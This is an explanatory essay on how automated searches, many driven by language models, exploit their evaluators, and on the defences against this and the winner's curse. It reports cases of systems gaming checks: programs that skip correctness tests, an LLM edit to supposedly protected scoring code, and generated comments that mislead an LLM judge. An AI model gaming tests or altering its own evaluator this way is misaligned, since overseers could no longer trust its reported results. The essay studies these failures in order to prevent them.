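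A candidate scored against an opponent can win by disabling the opponent. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by making its first move extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.

A candidate can score highly by avoiding the check that its answer is correct, as happened at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo. In February 2025 it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write fast programs for Nvidia's graphics processors, and claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times for some operations. Outside programmers ran the published code and could not reproduce the gains. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation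 code, which in a number of cases let a program avoid the correctness check. The company apologised and said it would revise its results.

### An audit of 600 searches

Anecdotes show that exploits happen, but not how often or how much they distort a comparison. Oved and colleagues provide some figures in their study of token costs. They ran each of three evolutionary methods (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) 40 times on each of five tasks, using different random seeds and 200 iterations per run. This gave 600 runs and 120,000 proposed programs. For comparison, they drew 8,000 independent programs per task.

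Three tasks came from research on computer systems: scheduling transactions, planning data broadcasts between cloud sites (Cloudcast), and scheduling work on servers that run language models (PRISM). The other two were mathematical. In circle packing, the goal is to fill a square as well as possible with circles that don't overlap. In the Heilbronn problem, the goal is to place points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

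Oved and colleagues checked whether the best program from each run did the whole task. The table gives their results. "Advantage" is the best evolved score divided by the best score from independent sampling with the same number of tokens, so 1.00 means that evolution did no better than sampling.

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program was affected | Effect of removing it |
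|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions | A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 | Advantage fell from 5.06 to 1.02 |
| Cloudcast | A plan that delivered no data | 2 of 113 | Less than 0.1% |
| Cloudcast | A plan with false prices | 2 of 113 | Advantage fell from 1.08 to 1.05 |
| PRISM | A server that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 | None, because a check had already excluded these programs |
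| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | None |
| Heilbronn | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | None |

AdaEvolve's advantage on this task fell from 5.06 to 1.02, and OpenEvolve's fell from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX's stayed at 1.04 because the best program in each of its 40 runs scheduled every transaction.

PRISM had by far the most exploits, but they did less damage there than on the transaction task, because PRISM's logs recorded how many requests each program answered and a simple check removed the exploits. Without that check, the highest-scoring program from each of the three methods would have been one that ignored most requests. On the transaction task, only one run in 40 ended with an exploit, but those few runs produced the headline result.

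The two mathematical tasks served as controls because their evaluators validated the output. The Heilbronn evaluator rejected any answer that did not place every point inside the triangle. Neither task produced an exploit, and the audit found evolution's lead on Heilbronn to be real. This fits the view that checking outputs prevents exploits, but it does not show that checking made the difference, because the mathematical tasks differ from the systems tasks in other ways. Most importantly, they ask for a finished object that a few lines of code can check. Circle packing can also be exploited. Another search, using different software, returned scores above ten billion on a circle-packing problem where the best valid score was about 2.64.

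Whether a search exploits a gap in the evaluator can also depend on the language model. The main runs used GPT-5 mini. When Oved and colleagues repeated the systems tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of the 118 transaction winners they examined left out a transaction, though three Cloudcast winners still gave false prices. An evaluator may therefore have a gap even if runs with one model never exploited it.

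### How selection multiplies an exploit

A candidate passes an exploit on to its descendants, whereas a lucky score usually fades when the search measures those descendants. Vesper, the system described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026), keeps up to five programs on each of five "islands", which evolve separately. In 70% of its steps, it picks a parent from the top fifth of an island, which is a single program when the island is full. If that program uses an exploit, about seven of the next ten new programs on the island will be edited versions of it, and edits to other parts of the code leave the exploit in place. After every 50 programs, Vesper also copies the top scorers to neighbouring islands.

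In the worst transaction run that Oved and colleagues examined, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the score it produced. Someone who distrusted the winner would have had to go down to the seventieth distinct program to find one that didn't use the exploit.

Repeating the search adds to the problem, because people report the best of several runs. If each run has a probability p of ending in an exploit that outscores every honest program, the probability that the best of k runs is an exploit is

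1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 3/120, or 2.5%, the chance of at least one exploit is 22% in ten runs and 64% in 40. This assumes that every run has the same chance of an exploit, which was not quite true here because EvoX had none. But it shows how a fault that affects one run in 40 can spoil most published results.

An exploit can also displace a real discovery. In a run of 1,500 iterations, Poudel and colleagues' search started from a poor family of eviction policies and by iteration 1,073 had found one that scored 90.7. It combined the same three signals as the best policy in their paper, which they had reached only after redesigning the search themselves. At iteration 1,264, a program that kept the whole cache took first place with a score of 95.6. The search did not retain the earlier policy, and the researchers could recover it only from their records. This was a single run, so the discovery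 may have been luck.

### Requirements on the output

The most direct defence is to reject any candidate whose output breaks a stated requirement, whatever its score. Poudel and colleagues now treat a policy that keeps the wrong number of tokens as invalid instead of giving it a low score, and the PRISM check works similarly. This defence has the clearest measured effects. The KV-cache programs fell from 95.6 to 68.2 and 27.0, and AdaEvolve's fivefold advantage disappeared. These figures show what a check removes from a finished search, but none comes from comparing a search that had the check from the start with one that did not.

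Each requirement has to exclude exploits without excluding good designs. The rule "keep exactly k tokens" suits policies that judge tokens one at a time, but it would have rejected the best policy in the KV-cache paper. That policy keeps or discards tokens in chunks of 20, so it cannot keep exactly k tokens for every k. Poudel and colleagues wrote a looser rule for such policies, which leaves more room for exploits but still forbids duplicates and positions outside the prompt.

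Strict requirements can also leave a search with nothing to build on, as Layzell found with his oscillators. One of the mathematicians using AlphaEvolve wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few hyperplanes (flat surfaces in many dimensions) as possible. If only complete solutions earned credit, the score would not rise as the search got closer to one. The mathematician suggested giving credit for cutting most of the edges, but worried that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". The AlphaEvolve team proposed a large penalty for each missed edge, which lets the search pass through incomplete solutions but still favors complete ones. The final answer needs a separate check that every edge is cut, because under any finite penalty a candidate may gain more from dropping a hyperplane than it loses on the missed edges.

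A check also catches only violations of the requirement it tests. The plans with false prices passed a check on delivery because they delivered all the data.

### Protecting the evaluator's code

If a program can rewrite the code that scores it, no other check is reliable. In the KV-cache search, Poudel and colleagues used comments to mark the start and end of the code that the language model was allowed to edit, and assumed that OpenEvolve would enforce these limits. But the standard prompt did not mention the markers, and the software accepted edits anywhere in the file. The exploit at iteration 1,264 was an edit to the supposedly protected function that selects which tokens to keep, and it removed the same five-character suffix as before.

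Poudel and colleagues propose a change of about ten lines that would reject edits outside the markers, and a sentence in the prompt to explain the rule. They have not reported a search with the change in place, so its effect is unmeasured. The case for it is still strong, because it would have blocked that edit and takes little work to add.

Protecting the scoring code does not stop a program from submitting false data. AlphaEvolve's evaluation function was already protected when its users found exploits, including the list with a false length. Protection is also harder when coding agents do the searching. Vesper's agents read files, run tests and correct their own mistakes, and they have unrestricted access to their workspace. Removing that access would make them much less useful. An engineer can let an agent practise on a copy of the evaluator and score its final program with a clean copy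 elsewhere. This protects the scoring code but still lets the agent study it for weaknesses.

### Small edits

*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews ten searches for better algorithms in computer systems, including the transaction, Cloudcast and PRISM problems. It recommends restricting edits to prevent exploits. One way is to have the language model make small changes instead of rewriting the whole program. Small changes are easier to review and give the model less chance to alter something important by accident.

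Asking for small edits is only a recommended defence against exploits, though, and the KV-cache runs are evidence against relying on it. OpenEvolve was already asking for small edits in those runs, and deleting five characters was enough for an exploit. The risk depends on whether an edit can reach the code that enforces a requirement, and a short edit can reach it as easily as a long one.

Small edits may also keep a search near its starting point. Four runs of 500 iterations that started in the poor family of eviction policies never left it, even when Poudel and colleagues increased the number of islands and the randomness of the edits. They suspect that runs with a stronger language model might have left the family, so the size of the edits may not be the only cause.

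### Running the winners again

Re-running every candidate would double the work of evaluation. Oved and colleagues instead went through each run in order and re-ran a program only when its recorded score beat that of the best program that had passed so far. This took about six re-runs per search instead of 200. They wanted to credit each run with its best valid program, not just reject an invalid winner. This failed for the three affected runs on the transaction task, which they had to leave out because exploits had filled the upper part of the archive.

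The re-run has to measure something the original evaluator did not. Oved and colleagues exposed the incomplete schedules by counting transactions, but the false-price plans got the same false bill the second time. Seven Cloudcast winners failed to run again. The researchers recommend recording a single number for each candidate during the search, such as the fraction of the work it completed. This would have made the re-runs unnecessary, but it is hard to know in advance which number to record.

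Cheng and colleagues argue that systems research suits automated search partly because correctness is easy to verify, for example by checking that a load balancer schedules every task it receives. The transaction audit supports their claim that such a check is easy, since it amounts to counting to 300. But the evaluator that Oved and colleagues used, which came from a benchmark by an overlapping group of researchers, did not include this check.

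### A second agent that inspects candidates

A fixed check finds only the faults its author thought of, but an inspector that reads the code might notice others. In Vesper, a second agent reads each program after the evaluator has scored it and decides whether the program solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper does not use programs that the agent judges to be exploits as parents.

Ishibashi and colleagues tested this on a problem that asks for 26 circles in a square of side 1, with the largest possible sum of radii. Each condition had two runs and a budget of 40 million tokens. The inspector rejected 7.8% of the programs written by a strong model, GPT-5.2-Codex, or 16.6% in a version where agents could consult a database of earlier attempts. It rejected none of the programs written by the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini.

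Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. The uninspected runs partly support this, since the strong model's highest raw scores exceeded ten billion and the small model's were all plausible. But the evidence comes from one task and two models from one company. The paper also does not report how often the inspector was right, so the percentages measure suspected exploits, not confirmed ones.

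It is also unclear whether inspection helped the search. The table of scores does not support the text's claim that inspection improved the strong model's results. Without the database, the best valid score was 2.63599 whether or not inspection was used. With the database, the best score was lower with inspection (2.63110) than without it (2.63599). Inspection used tokens that could have been used to generate more candidates, and the strong model produced about a quarter fewer programs when the inspector was running. The small model, which had no exploits to remove, did worse with inspection both with and without the database.

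In the uninspected runs, the researchers simply discarded every score above 3 afterwards. Geometry justifies the cut-off. Circles that do not overlap have a total area of at most 1, the area of the square, so πΣr² ≤ 1. For 26 circles, the sum of the radii can then be no more than

√(26 × Σr²) ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88.

Any score above 3 is therefore impossible. Applying this rule takes almost no computation and never rejects a valid packing, but it would miss a false score of 2.7, which would beat the record. Checking each circle's position and radius would catch that too. For a problem this easy to verify, an exact check is better than an inspector. An inspector is more useful where nobody can write such a check, but its judgments are also harder to verify there. The inspector is a trained model that a program may mislead, and it may reject a valid program for looking odd, as Hodjat's colleagues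 nearly did with the multiplexer program.

Before a search starts, AlphaEvolve uses a critique agent to check the problem statement and the evaluation function for weaknesses that the developers have seen before. A full search can take days and thousands of calls to a language model, so finding a loophole beforehand saves a lot of computing. Bäuerle and colleagues describe the agent as effective against common exploits, but they give no figures and did not compare experiments with and without it. New exploits still appeared during the searches. The mathematicians often dealt with them by running a short trial, looking at pictures of the best constructions, correcting the evaluation function and starting again.

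## What goes wrong when the evaluator is itself a trained model?

When a real measurement is slow or expensive, a search can take its scores from a trained model instead. For example, a chemist cannot make every molecule that a program proposes, and no formula defines a harmful chatbot answer. Many exploits of hand-written evaluators depend on a check the programmer left out, such as a count of transactions, and adding that check removes them. The errors of a trained evaluator are harder to repair because no single line of code causes them.

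### Why the errors favour the winner

Suppose a baker wants the best oven temperature for a cake. She bakes at 150, 160 and 170°C, and her tasters award 5, 6 and 7 marks out of 20. A straight line fits all three results perfectly and predicts full marks at 300°C, so a search over every temperature the oven allows will choose 300°C, which will burn the cake. If the baker had searched only up to 180°C, the same line would probably have led her to a good temperature.

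Training a model to fit examples limits its errors near those examples but may leave large errors elsewhere. An ordinary accuracy test rarely reveals these large errors, because the test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples.

Let f(x) be the true quality of candidate x, and let the model predict f̂(x) = f(x) + e(x). If x* is the best candidate and the search returns x̂, the one with the highest prediction, then f̂(x̂) ≥ f̂(x*), and so

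f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ e(x̂) − e(x*).

The left-hand side is the quality lost by relying on the model. An error that is the same for every candidate causes no loss, because the right-hand side is then zero. The loss can be large only if the model overrates the winner much more than it overrates the best candidate, and a search that ranges far from the training data has many chances to find such a winner.

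Even rare errors matter because a large search is likely to find them. If the model greatly overrates one candidate in 10,000, a random test of 1,000 candidates has less than a 10% chance of including one. A search through 120,000 will include about 12 and rank them near the top. Scoring the winner again with the same model usually gives the same score, so these errors belong to the gap, not the noise, in the formula score = quality + gap + noise. The same reasoning applies when a reward model, trained to predict people's preferences, picks the best of n answers from a chatbot.

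### Images evolved against a classifier

An image classifier returns a confidence for each class of object it has been trained to recognise. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used that confidence as a fitness metric and hoped the search would produce recognisable pictures. One of their networks, LeNet, was trained on 60,000 handwritten digits and misclassified fewer than 1% of test digits. The other, AlexNet, was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. The search used MAP-Elites, the algorithm that produced the elbow-walking robot, to keep the best image it found for each class.

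Each run of the evolutionary search took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that LeNet classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. None of the images looked like a digit to a person.

AlexNet's confidence depended on how the search built its images. When the search altered pixels one at a time, median confidence across the classes was only about 22% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes reached 99%. The researchers also evolved small networks that computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tend to draw symmetrical and repeating patterns. Median confidence in these networks' images reached 88% after 5,000 generations, similar to AlexNet's confidence in real photographs, though most of these images were unrecognisable too. The evaluator was the same both times, so the risk of misleadingly high scores also depends on what the generator can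 easily make.

The patterned images contained features of their target classes. The one for "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of the sea, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. An image needed only the features that separate its class from the other 999, not the rest of the object. Many images repeated such a feature, and removing some of the copies often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly.

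Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because a classifier that learns the probability of a label given an image, p(y|x), divides the space of all possible images among its classes. The region it assigns to starfish may be far larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy, so an image deep inside the region can earn high confidence without resembling any of those photographs. A model that also estimated p(x), the probability of the image itself, could discount its confidence in improbable images. Nguyen and colleagues could not test this because the models of that kind available at the time could not handle images as large as ImageNet's.

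### A controller evolved inside a learned game

A trained model can also replace the whole environment in which a search tests its candidates. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) did this in *World Models* with a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 games exceeds 750.

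"World Models" (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die in it. Together the two networks could run an imitation of the game. An evolutionary algorithm then searched for the 1,088 numbers that define a simple controller, and scored each candidate by how long it survived in the imitation.

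In early experiments, the search found a controller whose movements sometimes kept the imitation monsters from ever firing. Its movements could also make a fireball vanish as it began to form. Movement has neither effect in the real game. The controller also received the second network's internal state as an input, which made such errors easier to exploit. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

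The remedy was to make the simulator more random. The second network gives probabilities for several possible next frames instead of predicting just one, and a setting called the temperature controls how often the simulator picks an unlikely frame. The table shows the average scores, with the spread between games after the ± sign.

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
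|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random actions | not applicable | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the simulator produced only the most likely events, in which the monsters did not fire whatever the player did. Any controller could get an almost perfect score, so the search did not favour controllers that dodged. The controller it selected did slightly worse in the real game than random actions. At a higher temperature, the simulator could also produce the less likely events in which monsters fire. The fireballs' paths varied more too, so a movement that made one fireball vanish might fail against the next. Dodging was therefore more reliable than a trick that worked only when the simulator repeated a particular error.

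Too much randomness made the simulated game so hard that the search learned less. The controller trained at a temperature of 1.30 scored lower in the real game than the one trained at 1.15, though it was more consistent. Randomness also did not fix every error in the simulator, which failed to keep track of the number of monsters at any temperature. Someone who saw only the simulated scores would have chosen 0.10, which had the lowest score in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber had to test the controllers in the real game to find out that 1.15 was best.

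### A dispute over optimised molecules

Drug designers use trained models to predict whether a molecule will act on a particular protein, and then search for molecules with high predicted activity. Renz and colleagues warned in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (2019) that such searches can fail in ways the usual performance measures do not detect. In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (2022), Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto repeat one of the 2019 paper's experiments and dispute what it shows.

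Renz's team split three public datasets, each on a different protein, in half. For each dataset, they trained three random forests, which score a molecule by the share of their decision trees that classify it as active. The guiding model learned from the first half and supplied the fitness metric. One control model learned from the same half with a different random seed, and the other learned from the second half. Neither control model influenced the search.

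Renz's team tried three search methods. With each one, the guiding model's scores rose during the search, while the control models' scores lagged well behind and sometimes fell. The team reasoned that a molecule with a useful feature should score well on all three models, and concluded that the search was exploiting quirks of the guiding model or of its half of the data.

Langevin and colleagues object that this assumes the models agreed about high-scoring molecules before the search began. They set aside a tenth of each dataset, enlarged this sample with close chemical variants, and scored the molecules with all three models. The models already disagreed. The gap between the guiding model and the control model, which was trained on the other half of the data, grew with the guiding score, reaching about 0.3 for the highest scorers. In the data for the protein EGFR, even the molecules with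 the highest guiding scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, scored below 0.2 on the control model. A search that found more molecules like these would therefore produce a gap without exploiting anything unusual.

They then estimated how large a gap to expect. For each guiding score the search reached, they drew control scores from set-aside molecules with similar guiding scores and calculated a range that should contain 95% of them. The control scores recorded during the searches did not fall below this range.

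Finally, they ran the searches again in two settings where the models agreed beforehand, and the gap almost disappeared in both. In the first, on a different protein, they paired similar molecules and put one from each pair in each half of the data. In the second, they used one of the original datasets but gave the forests more trees and stopped the trees from fitting single molecules.

The original experiment shows that a high score on one model is poor evidence of a high score on another, but without a comparison from before the search, it cannot show that the search caused the difference. The later one shows that a gap of about this size was to be expected anyway. Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that this does not rule out exploitation. Checking whether scores fall within a range that contains 95% of expected scores is a lenient test. The second set of searches also started from the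 set-aside molecules, where the models were most reliable, rather than from a random sample of a much larger database. This change may account for some of the improvement.

The dispute affects how to fix the problem more than whether to trust the score. If the models' scores differ from the start, the chemist needs better data or models less prone to fitting chance patterns. The datasets had between 667 and 842 molecules, and the EGFR set contained only 40 active ones. If the search makes the scores diverge, the chemist also needs to restrict the search. Renz's team suggested stopping it when the control scores stop rising, but this requires setting aside much of the data for the control model, and half of the EGFR set has only about 20 active molecules.

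Both experiments compare models with other models, but only laboratory tests can show whether a molecule works. Even in the searches where the control scores kept up with the guiding score, one method produced molecules that a chemist would reject on sight, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds.

### Language models as judges

A language model can judge things that are hard to measure with a formula, such as which skills a programming puzzle requires. *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) presents ACES, a search for varied and difficult Python puzzles. One language model writes the puzzles, using earlier puzzles in its prompt as examples. Another labels each puzzle with the skills needed to solve it, such as string manipulation or dynamic programming. The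 goal is to fill an archive with puzzles that cover as many combinations of skills as possible.

Dharna and colleagues describe a test that started with only three puzzles in the archive. The generator began to put a comment at the top of its code listing advanced skills that the puzzle supposedly needed, even when the code was a simple script that needed none of them. The labelling model copied the list from the comment, so most of the archive filled up and the search appeared to have produced a great variety of puzzles. Archived puzzles served as examples for new ones, so a misleading comment could also spread, much as an exploit passes from parent to offspring.

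The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code. This removes the easiest way to mislead it, but function and variable names can still do so, for example when a program defines a tree-search function that it never uses. A stronger check would be to delete parts of the solution and see whether it still works.

ACES measured difficulty more safely, by giving each puzzle to a language model, Llama-3-70B, and scoring the puzzle higher the less often the model solved it. A search could still have exploited this by finding puzzles that were hard only for Llama. But Pourcel and colleagues tested the puzzles on 11 language models and found them on average three times as challenging as those in existing benchmarks, so the difficulty was not limited to Llama.

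Rainbow Teaming had a similar problem. It searched for prompts that make a chatbot give unsafe answers, so that developers could fix the weakness. Its fitness metric was the probability, as estimated by a reward model, that the chatbot's answer was unsafe. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the search produced prompts so unlike ordinary text that the reward model began to classify safe answers as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that had not produced unsafe answers.

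The team replaced the score with a judge that compares two answers, which Samvelyan describes as more resistant to exploits. This is plausibly because an error that affects both answers equally cancels out in a comparison, as the inequality above would suggest. The error would not cancel if only the newer prompt misled the judge. The two accounts show that a search can mislead a language-model judge, but they include no measurements of how often this happens or how much the comparison helped.

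### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

One defence is to train several models and distrust any candidate on which they disagree. If m(x) is the average of their predictions and s(x) is the spread, the search maximises

m(x) − k·s(x),

where k sets the size of the penalty. This works if the models err in different ways far from their data. It fails if they share an error. Three straight lines, each fitted to a different pair of the baker's results, would all predict 20 marks at 300°C, with no spread at all.

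Separately trained image classifiers can share errors. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images against one network and tested them on a second, which had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. For the ImageNet networks, about 64% of the images received the same label from both, and about 6% received the same label from both with more than 99% confidence. For the digit networks, 27% met that stricter standard. Penalizing disagreement between the networks would barely lower the scores of these high-confidence images. The search used only the first network's scores, so a search against both would probably have found more such images.

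The researchers also evolved images to maximize the average confidence of three networks of different designs, without a penalty for disagreement. Exploits were harder to find, but after 4,000 generations the search still reached at least 90% average confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes. The median confidence was 65%, compared with 88% for a single network after 5,000 generations. Two of the three networks were similar in design, and all three had learned from ImageNet, so a more varied ensemble might have been more resistant to exploits.

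Some models estimate their own uncertainty instead. Ha and Schmidhuber write that this only partly solves the problem with learned simulators. Any penalty on unfamiliar candidates also lowers the scores of good ones, which may be the discoveries the search was meant to find.

### Conservative surrogates

A conservative surrogate learns to give low scores to the candidates that a search would otherwise exploit. During training, the engineer repeatedly runs a search against the current model and adds a term to the training loss:

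loss = prediction error on the data + α × (average prediction for candidates the search finds − average prediction for the data).

Reducing the loss lowers the predictions for whatever the search finds and keeps those for real examples from falling. If the baker fitted a flexible curve in this way, the search would first pick 300°C, and training would lower the curve there. The two steps would repeat until the highest predictions were close to the temperatures she had tried.

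The method assumes that the search's unfamiliar results are bad, without measuring any of them. If α is too small, the burnt cake still gets the highest score. If it is too large, the search returns something very close to the best example in the data, and the baker stays at 170°C although 180°C might be better. Choosing α well requires some real measurements, as choosing the temperature did in the Doom experiment.

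Nguyen and colleagues tried something similar with their classifiers. They collected evolved images, labelled them all as a new "fooling" class, retrained the network and ran the search again. For ImageNet, the median confidence fell from 88% to 12%. This worked only when the new class had far more examples than the others (9,000 compared with 1,300), which is roughly equivalent to a large α. For the digit network, 15 rounds of retraining did not help, and new unrecognisable images still reached 99.99% confidence. They suspect that the patterned images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits.

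The retraining that helped on ImageNet also made the network reject many recognisable pictures. The researchers showed it 70 that people had bred on a website using the same kind of image generator, and it put 45 of them in the new class. It had learned to detect the generator's style. This is a reasonable way to block the exploits, but a search for recognisable pictures would also have lost most of its successes.

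### Real measurements

The most reliable correction is to measure some of the search's top-scoring candidates directly and retrain the model on the results. A candidate that the model overrates then wastes one evaluation instead of being chosen as the winner. If the baker tries 300°C and the tasters give the burnt cake no marks, a smooth curve through all four results peaks at about 210°C. She bakes at that temperature next, and a few more rounds should bring her close to the best one. Bayesian optimisation works this way.

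Ha and Schmidhuber propose the same loop for learned simulators: play the real game with the current controller, add the recordings to the training data, retrain the simulator and search again. Harder games would need this, because random play never reaches most of what a skilled player sees. Their tasks were simple enough that one round sufficed, so their results do not show how well the loop works.

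Each measurement corrects the model only near the candidate measured, and a large search space can hold more errors than anyone can measure. In the 15 failed rounds with the digit network, each round corrected the exploits already found, and the next search found others. The model's top-scoring candidates may also share one error, as the 69 top programs in the transaction search shared one exploit. A chemist who can make only ten molecules learns little if all ten reflect the same error, and would do better to include different kinds of molecule, some with lower predictions but closer to the training data.

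## Why is the best score usually too good to be true?

Even if a metric is right on average for every candidate and no candidate cheats, the winner's score will usually be too high. In the formula score = quality + gap + noise, the gap is then zero and the noise averages zero, but selection favours candidates whose noise happens to be positive (the winner's curse).

Let b be the candidate with the highest true quality and w the candidate with the highest score. The score of w is at least as high as b's score, which on average equals b's true quality. Since w's true quality cannot exceed b's, the winning score is on average at least as high as w's true quality.

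Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the recommended project will, on average, be worth less than estimated.

### How large the excess is

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three projects are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85.

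More generally, take n equally good candidates of quality q whose errors have standard deviation s. Candidate i scores q + s·zᵢ, where zᵢ is a standard normal variable, and the best score exceeds the truth by an average of

s·κₙ, where κₙ = E[max(z₁, …, zₙ)].

To see how fast κₙ grows, write z* for the largest of the zᵢ and choose any t > 0. Then exp(t·z*) is one of the n terms exp(t·zᵢ), so it cannot exceed their sum. Each term has a mean of exp(t²/2), and therefore

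exp(t·κₙ) ≤ E[exp(t·z*)] ≤ n·exp(t²/2).

The left-hand inequality holds because the exponential curve bends upwards. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives κₙ ≤ (ln n)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n), where it equals √(2 ln n). For independent errors, κₙ approaches this bound slowly as n grows. It is 1.03 for four candidates, compared with a bound of 1.67, and 3.24 for 1,000 candidates, compared with a bound of 3.72.

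Suppose a team tests 1,000 models on 1,000 questions, and every model has a true accuracy of 80%. Each score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or 1.26 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best score should be about 3.24 standard errors above the true accuracy, or 80 + 3.24 × 1.26 = 84.1%.

| Models tested | κₙ | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 81.9% |
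| 100 | 2.51 | 83.2% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 84.1% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 84.9% |

An ordinary 95% confidence interval around 84.1% runs from about 82% to 86%. It misses the true value because it is valid only for a model chosen before seeing the scores. Adding questions reduces the overestimate much more than testing fewer models does. With 4,000 questions, the best of the 1,000 models would score about 82%.

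Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, compared this kind of theory with real searches. In their experiments, a language model wrote four new versions of its own instructions and kept the best one if it beat the current version on a set of selection items. They also measured accuracy on 600 held-out items. For changes accepted in the first round, the gain on the selection items exceeded the held-out gain by an average of 9.1 points with 16 selection items, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256. Their theory predicted 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3. The agreement holds only on average. On one task with 16 selection items, the excess was 12.9 points, compared with a prediction of 7.0.

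Their model also includes the rule that a change must beat the current version, which adds to the excess and can produce one even with a single candidate. A change that really lowers accuracy by one standard error will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. When it does, its measured effect is too high by an average of 1.53 standard errors.

### Errors that candidates share

The figure of 84.1% is an upper-end case because real candidates seldom have independent errors. If all the models answer the same questions, an easy set of questions raises every score together. That shared luck does not affect which model wins. Only the luck that differs between models does, and if any two errors have correlation ρ, the expected excess is

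s·κₙ·√(1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.75, the excess for the 1,000 models halves from 4.1 points to about 2. The derivation of the √(2 ln n) bound does not assume independence, so it holds for correlated errors too. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random graphs, notes that independent errors are the worst case when n is large.

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured the excess in Orcetra, their program, which tries dozens of prediction models on a table of data within about a minute. Picking the best test score inflated the reported accuracy by at most 0.27 points, about a fifth of the bound. They attribute the gap between the inflation and the bound to the candidates sharing the same test rows. Real differences in quality would also reduce the excess, because weak candidates have little chance of winning by luck.

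### When some candidates really are better

If candidates differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose their true qualities follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and the noise has variance s². A candidate with score y then has an expected true quality of

m + h(y − m), where h = τ²/(τ² + s²).

Here h is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. Statisticians call this correction *shrinkage*, because it pulls each score towards the mean. Hu and Tang point out that animal breeders use the same equation to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring.

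Suppose the true accuracy of the 1,000 models has a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 1 point. The noise variance is 1.6, so the share of score variance that comes from true accuracy is h = 1/(1 + 1.6) = 0.38. The scores have a standard deviation of √2.6, or 1.61 points, so the highest score should be about 80 + 3.24 × 1.61 = 85.2%. The expected true accuracy of the model with that score is 80 + 0.38 × 5.2 = 82.0%.

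More than three points of the lead are luck, but the winner is still expected to be two points better than the average model. It is also the best choice the team can make from these scores. Shrinkage preserves the order of equally noisy scores, so the candidate with the highest score also has the highest expected quality. Another model may be better (the best of the 1,000 should have a true accuracy of about 83.2%), but the team can't tell which one from the scores.

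Smith and Winkler's *Correction to The Optimizer's Curse* (2007) shows that when projects' true values are further apart, the highest estimate is less inflated and more likely to belong to the best project. Its example has three projects with evenly spaced true values. When the spacing is zero, the expected disappointment (the average inflation of the highest estimate) is 0.85, and each project has a 33% chance of being chosen. With a spacing of one standard deviation of the error, the disappointment is 0.54 and the best project is chosen 73% of the time. At two standard deviations, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. The original paper gave the last two disappointments as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error.

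Shrinkage can change how the models rank when some scores are noisier than others. If one of the models scored 86% on only 100 questions, its noise variance would be 16 and h would be 1/17, so its expected accuracy would be 80.4%. A model that scored 84% on 1,000 questions would have an expected accuracy of 81.5%, so the team should prefer it.

### When noise leads to a worse choice

A search that adjusts more settings has more ways to fit chance patterns in its data. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) compared two versions of a classifier on 13 standard datasets, one with a single scale for all the input variables and one with a separate scale for each. The second version can match the first by making all its scales equal, so with ideal settings it would never do worse.

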